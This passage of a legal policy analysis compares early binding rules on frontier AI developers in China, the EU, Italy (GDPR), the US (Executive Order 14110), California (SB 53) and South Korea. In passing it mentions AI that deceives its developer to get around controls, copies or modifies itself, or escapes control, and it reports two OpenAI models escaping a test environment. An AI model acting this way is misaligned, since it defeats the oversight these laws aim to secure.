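China had binding rules on generative AI before the Interim Measures. On 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the CAC and two ministries issued rules on "deep synthesis", which took effect on 10 January 2023. Article 23, in AGORA's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), defines the term to include not only deepfakes but also technology for generating text and "question-and-answer dialogues", so the rules already covered chatbots.

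The deep synthesis rules bind both service providers and "technical supporters", meaning anyone who provides technical support for a deep synthesis service. A developer that supplies the language model for another firm's chatbot seems to qualify. Technical supporters must keep training data secure, review their algorithms periodically, file with the regulator and cooperate with inspections. They must also assess the security of tools that generate faces or voices, or other content that might affect national security or the public interest.

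At least one large company acted on the deep synthesis rules before the Interim Measures took effect. On 31 July 2023, a leading app store operator removed nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT services in China. 解 and 赵 report that the operator cited the rules and told developers that their apps lacked the necessary permits.

China's binding rules first covered companies that supply text-generating models in January 2023, when the deep synthesis rules took effect, more than two and a half years before the EU duties applied. The Interim Measures have a better claim to be the first to regulate how companies train such models. Article 7 of the Interim Measures explicitly mentions pre-training, while the deep synthesis rules define training data as "annotated or benchmark datasets", which may leave out the raw text used in pre-training.

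### Whether the Measures count

China can be argued to have come first because, from August 2023, a company offering its own language model to the Chinese public had legal duties covering its training data and its model's output. Regulators could suspend the service from the same date. The European Commission did not get comparable powers over models until August 2026.

Defenders of the EU's claim can point out that no legislature passed the Measures. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), by three Han Kun lawyers, places China's AI rules among the departmental rules and other regulatory documents that agencies issue under broader statutes. China Justice Observer's legal database entry, *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定* (2022), likewise classes the deep synthesis provisions as a departmental rule. Such rules rank below statutes in China, but companies must obey them and regulators can punish violations. The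 objection therefore succeeds only if "law" is read narrowly to mean a statute passed by a legislature.

The Measures regulate public services, while Chapter V of the EU Act regulates models. But the EU duties also depend on release, since they apply to models that a company places on the EU market or trains with that aim. Both regimes cover training once a company plans to release its model, and both largely do not apply to pure research. The EU Act clearly covers a model offered for download, whereas it is doubtful whether publishing a model's weights, with no chatbot or API, counts as a generative AI service under the Chinese rules. The EU also expects some companies to notify the regulator before training begins, and the Measures contain no such duty.

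The Measures set no threshold for compute or capability, so they treat a small start-up and a leading developer alike. This is a fair reason not to call them a frontier AI law, but a weaker reason to doubt that they bind frontier developers, since a general rule can bind them too.

The EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk, 10^25 FLOP of training compute, would have covered few Chinese models, if any, before August 2025. The Chinese rules applied to DeepSeek-V3, but the EU's presumption would not have, because the model used only about a third of that compute. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, from September 2024, has about 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 18 trillion tokens. The Commission's approximation gives 6 × (72 × 10^9) × (18 × 10^12), or about 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP, also below the threshold. Moonshot's Kimi K2, released in July 2025, has 32 billion active parameters and was trained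 on 15.5 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP. ByteDance and Zhipu did not publish the figures needed to estimate compute for their largest closed models, so one of those may have crossed the threshold.

On a strict reading of "frontier", the Measures may not have bound any frontier developer when they took effect in August 2023. The most capable public model was then OpenAI's GPT-4, and OpenAI did not offer its services in mainland China. The Chinese developers subject to the Measures trailed well behind. That had changed by the end of 2024, when DeepSeek came close to the frontier with V3, seven months before the EU duties began to apply.

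The most serious objection is that the Measures address dangers other than catastrophic harm. Of the 31 risks in the technical standards, eight concern socialist values and prohibited content, nine concern discrimination, twelve concern commercial violations or the rights of others, and two concern inaccurate or unreliable answers. "Endangering national security" and promoting terrorism could overlap with catastrophic harm, but no item deals specifically with a model that helps someone make a biological weapon or escapes its developer's control. A 10% failure rate may be tolerable for offensive or misleading answers, but it would make little sense as a limit on usable instructions for a weapon.

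TC260-003 told companies to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to focus on risks such as malware and chemical or biological weapons. But it set no test for these risks, and the requirements in the 2025 standard have no equivalent passage. Article 55 of the EU Act makes assessing and mitigating systemic risk a legal duty. The Measures set binding rules on generative AI before the Act did, but they imposed no comparable duty.

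### What China has added since

China has since added rules, mainly on content and the treatment of users. In March 2025 the government issued measures requiring labels on AI-generated material, which took effect that September (English translation in Sidley, 2025). Some labels must be visible or audible to users, while others are hidden in a file's data.

The next major addition concerned AI companions and other services that imitate a human personality and interact with people emotionally. The CAC published a draft in December 2025. *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）》速评* (贾 and 龙, 2026), a commentary on the draft, noted that China still had no statute devoted to AI, so the regulator had to rely on other laws, and that the draft did not apply only to Chinese companies. The government issued the final measures in 2026, and the filings completed that September and October included one service of this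 kind.

China's Cybersecurity Law, one of the country's main internet statutes, has included an article on AI since its amendments took effect in January 2026. The article commits the state to supporting research and strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision, but it does not itself require developers to test their models for catastrophic risks.

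## Other orders and laws that bound frontier developers

General laws already bound frontier developers, and Italy enforced one of them against OpenAI in 2023. On 30 March, ten days after a data breach at ChatGPT, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of users in Italy. OpenAI was a frontier developer by then, as it had released GPT-4 about two weeks before the order.

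The Garante acted under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, which has applied since May 2018. The Garante mainly objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a massive scale to train its algorithms, according to La Voce di New York's *ChatGPT bloccato in Italia* (2023). The order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it, the European Audiovisual Observatory notes, and OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT in Italy.

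Garante Privacy said in an April press statement, *ChatGPT*, that it would lift its restriction if OpenAI took a list of measures by the end of the month. OpenAI had to explain how it used personal data for training, let people object to that use and ask users their age. OpenAI restored ChatGPT on 28 April.

In December 2024, the Garante announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI. Tribunale di Roma (2026), the judgment in OpenAI's appeal, lists the alleged breaches, which included failing to report the data breach to the Garante and failing to show that OpenAI had identified a legal basis for training its models before it started. The court annulled the fine on 18 March 2026. Its full reasoning rested almost entirely on a procedural point, as PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine* (2026) reported. OpenAI had established an Irish subsidiary in 2024, and the GDPR gives the lead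 role to the regulator in the country where a company has its main EU establishment. The court therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had trained its models lawfully. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), written the day after the ruling, had interpreted it as overturning the substance of the Garante's decision.

Despite the annulment, a regulator did use a binding law in 2023 to keep a frontier developer's main product out of a large country for four weeks, more than two years before the AI Act's duties for models applied. If any law counts, the AI Act was not the first, and one of the earlier laws was the EU's own GDPR. But the GDPR protects personal data, so it would not have stopped OpenAI from releasing a model that could help someone build a weapon, provided the company had handled personal data lawfully.

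### What Executive Order 14110 demanded

The United States was the first of these jurisdictions to demand safety information specifically from frontier developers. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require reports from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or intended to (Federal Register, 2023). These are large general-purpose models that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons.

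Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23. A company had to report:

- its current and planned training, and how it protected that training against sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model's weights, or parameters, and how the company secured them
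- the results of red-team (adversarial) tests, and any steps the company had taken to make the model safer.

Anyone with a computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second also had to report its location and total computing power. Such a cluster would take about 12 days to perform 10^26 operations at full speed, or about 29 days at 40% of full speed, which is more realistic for a training run. The government could therefore see who was able to train a covered model within about a month, whether or not they had said they would.

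### Whether companies reported

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent companies a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline. The survey date comes from the bureau's later Federal Register proposal, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). On 29 January, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) announced that the government had used its powers to "compel" developers to report.

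The White House's *Key AI Accomplishments*, published in October 2024, says that companies had told the Commerce Department about their red-team results, their plans to train powerful models and their large computing clusters. The U.S. Department of Commerce said the same in nearly the same words. Neither named the companies, and the law restricts publication of what the companies submitted. These statements are good evidence that companies reported, but they do not show how complete the reports were.

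Probably only a few companies were involved. In September 2024, the bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, and noted that the threshold for models was higher than "all or virtually all models in use". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for example, was trained with less than half the threshold amount of compute. Some of the test results that companies submitted were therefore probably for unreleased models or models below the threshold. But the order also applied to companies that had not yet trained a covered model and only intended to develop one.

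Wilfully failing to report required information was a crime under the Defense Production Act, the 1950 statute behind the survey, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both (U.S. Code, *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*). The next section of the statute lets the government ask a court to order compliance. The fine would be negligible for a large developer, but the possibility of prison might have worried its executives.

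The September proposal would have turned the survey into a permanent system. Each quarter, a company would have had to email the bureau about any covered training or cluster it planned in the next six months, then answer the bureau's questions within 30 days. The bureau estimated that this would take new respondents a total of 5,000 hours a year, or about 330 hours each if there were 15.

The Commerce Department never finished the rule. In December 2024, the law firm Covington expected the incoming administration to halt it. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, almost a year after the survey went out, in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). The revocation ended the instruction to collect reports but left the Defense Production Act in place, so a later president could use it again. Trump's own order on advanced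 AI, Executive Order 14409 of 2026, relies on voluntary oversight and does not require companies to get a licence, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### Whether the reporting duty was law

An executive order is an instruction from the president to the government, so Order 14110 bound the Secretary of Commerce. The companies' duty to report came from a survey that the Commerce Department issued under the Defense Production Act, which lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". The duty was therefore based on a statute Congress had passed, though Congress never voted on reporting by AI developers.

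One could reasonably object to this use of the statute, because Congress wrote it to make sure that American industry could supply the national defence, and the order used it to learn about the safety of largely commercial products. Covington's *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023) pointed out that the order also did not identify which of the statute's powers it relied on. The bureau later named a power that Congress had added in 2003, which allows the collection of information for studies of the defence industry. It argued that makers of military equipment were already building AI into their products, so the government needed to know whether the most capable models were reliable and secure. The argument is plausible, but no court ruled on it before Trump revoked the order.

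In both the survey and China's Interim Measures, a government agency created a duty under a broader statute, so it is hard to count one as law and not the other. The survey was less like a law, however, in that the bureau sent it to companies it had identified, while the Measures apply to everyone who meets their conditions. The unfinished rule would have removed that difference.

A more important limit is that the order did not require companies to make their models safer, though they had to describe any steps they had taken to do so. Until the government issued guidance on red-teaming, they also had to submit the results of any relevant tests "that the company has conducted", but a company that had never tested whether its model could help someone develop a biological weapon did not have to run the test. Article 55 of the EU Act requires providers both to evaluate their models and to mitigate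 systemic risks.

The order let companies decide whether to test their models. A duty to report can still change behaviour, since few companies would want to tell the government that they had not tested their most powerful model.

### California's SB 53

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) reports that Newsom's office called it "first-in-the-nation frontier AI safety legislation". That claim is about the United States, so it is consistent with the EU having acted first. It is also consistent with the earlier federal survey, which was not legislation.

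*California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is anyone who has "trained, or initiated the training of" such a model. Unlike the EU Act's definition, this one does not depend on releasing the model or planning to, so it covers a company that starts a large enough training run even if only its own staff will use the model.

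The law places the heaviest duties on large frontier developers, whose annual revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeds $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evade control.

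When the company releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report that summarises its risk assessments and the role of any outside evaluators. Normally every three months, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of its assessments of the risks from using its models internally.

Smaller frontier developers must publish a simpler report when they release a model. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They also may not retaliate against safety staff who report serious dangers.

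The duty to report incidents covers loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The escape of two OpenAI models from a test environment in July 2026 would probably not have to be reported unless the models had deceived OpenAI in this way.

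SB 53 goes further than the federal survey because a large developer must have a framework and can be punished for breaking it. However, the company writes the framework itself, and the law does not set an acceptable level of risk. California can act if the company omits a required subject or violates its framework, but it has little basis for punishing a company that follows a weak framework. The European Commission, by contrast, can challenge whether a provider's measures are adequate under Article 55.

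Only California's attorney general can seek the law's civil penalties, and only against large frontier developers. The maximum is $1 million per violation. An earlier version of the bill allowed $10 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect three weeks later, on 22 January 2026. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reported that officials called its safety duties for frontier AI a world-first legislative step. The duties resemble Article 55 of the EU AI Act in form. Chambers' *A Blueprint for AI Governance* explains that Article 32 of the Korean law requires operators to identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout an AI system's life. They must also report the results to the science ministry, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), and the law applies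 to foreign systems that affect users in South Korea. A draft notice described in Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* would give operators seven days to report a serious incident.

Few companies, if any, had duties under South Korea's AI Basic Act at first. According to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, these duties apply only to systems that used at least 10^26 operations in training, use state-of-the-art technology, and have the potential for a broad impact on fundamental rights. ZwillGen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* confirms that a model must meet all the criteria. The South Korean government believed that no existing model anywhere did so when the law took effect.

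The penalties are also light. The ministry can fine an operator only if the operator ignores an order to correct a breach, and the maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,300. The government announced a grace period of at least a year, during which it would generally not investigate or fine anyone. The International Trade Administration notes an exception for serious social harm, such as loss of life or human rights violations.

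The officials' claim to be first is wrong, because the EU's duties had already applied in all 27 member states for more than five months. The mistake may come from overlooking Chapter V of the EU Act, which sets its own compute threshold. Jie contrasts South Korea's compute threshold with an EU approach based on how people use AI, which describes the Act's rules on high-risk systems but not Chapter V.

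South Korea also claims the first comprehensive set of AI laws, and here it has a better argument. Ynetnews' *South Korea launches landmark laws to regulate AI* (2026) notes that the South Korean law took full effect while the EU was still phasing in its own. But Yoo (2026), in *South Korea becomes second after EU to fully implement comprehensive AI law*, ranked South Korea second because the EU adopted its comprehensive law earlier. The two rankings use different dates and do not conflict on the facts.

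### When governments could impose penalties

The order changes if the test is when a government could punish a breach:

| Rules | Duties began | Penalties available from | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal survey | 26 January 2024 | 26 January 2024 | $10,000, a year in prison or both |
| EU Act, Articles 53–55 | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
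| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 22 January 2026 | January 2027 at the earliest, except for serious harm | 30 million won |

California's duties for frontier developers began five months after the EU's, but the state's attorney general could seek penalties seven months before the Commission could impose them. In March 2026, California could have sued a large developer that had not published a safety framework, while the Commission could not yet have fined the same company for ignoring Article 55.

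The federal survey came even earlier. It carried criminal penalties two and a half years before the Commission's powers began, but only for failing to provide information. China's power to suspend services dates from August 2023, before any of these, but it does not target frontier models or catastrophic risks.

The Commission's enforcement powers took effect later than California's, but it can impose much larger fines. For a company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is several hundred times what California can seek for a single violation.
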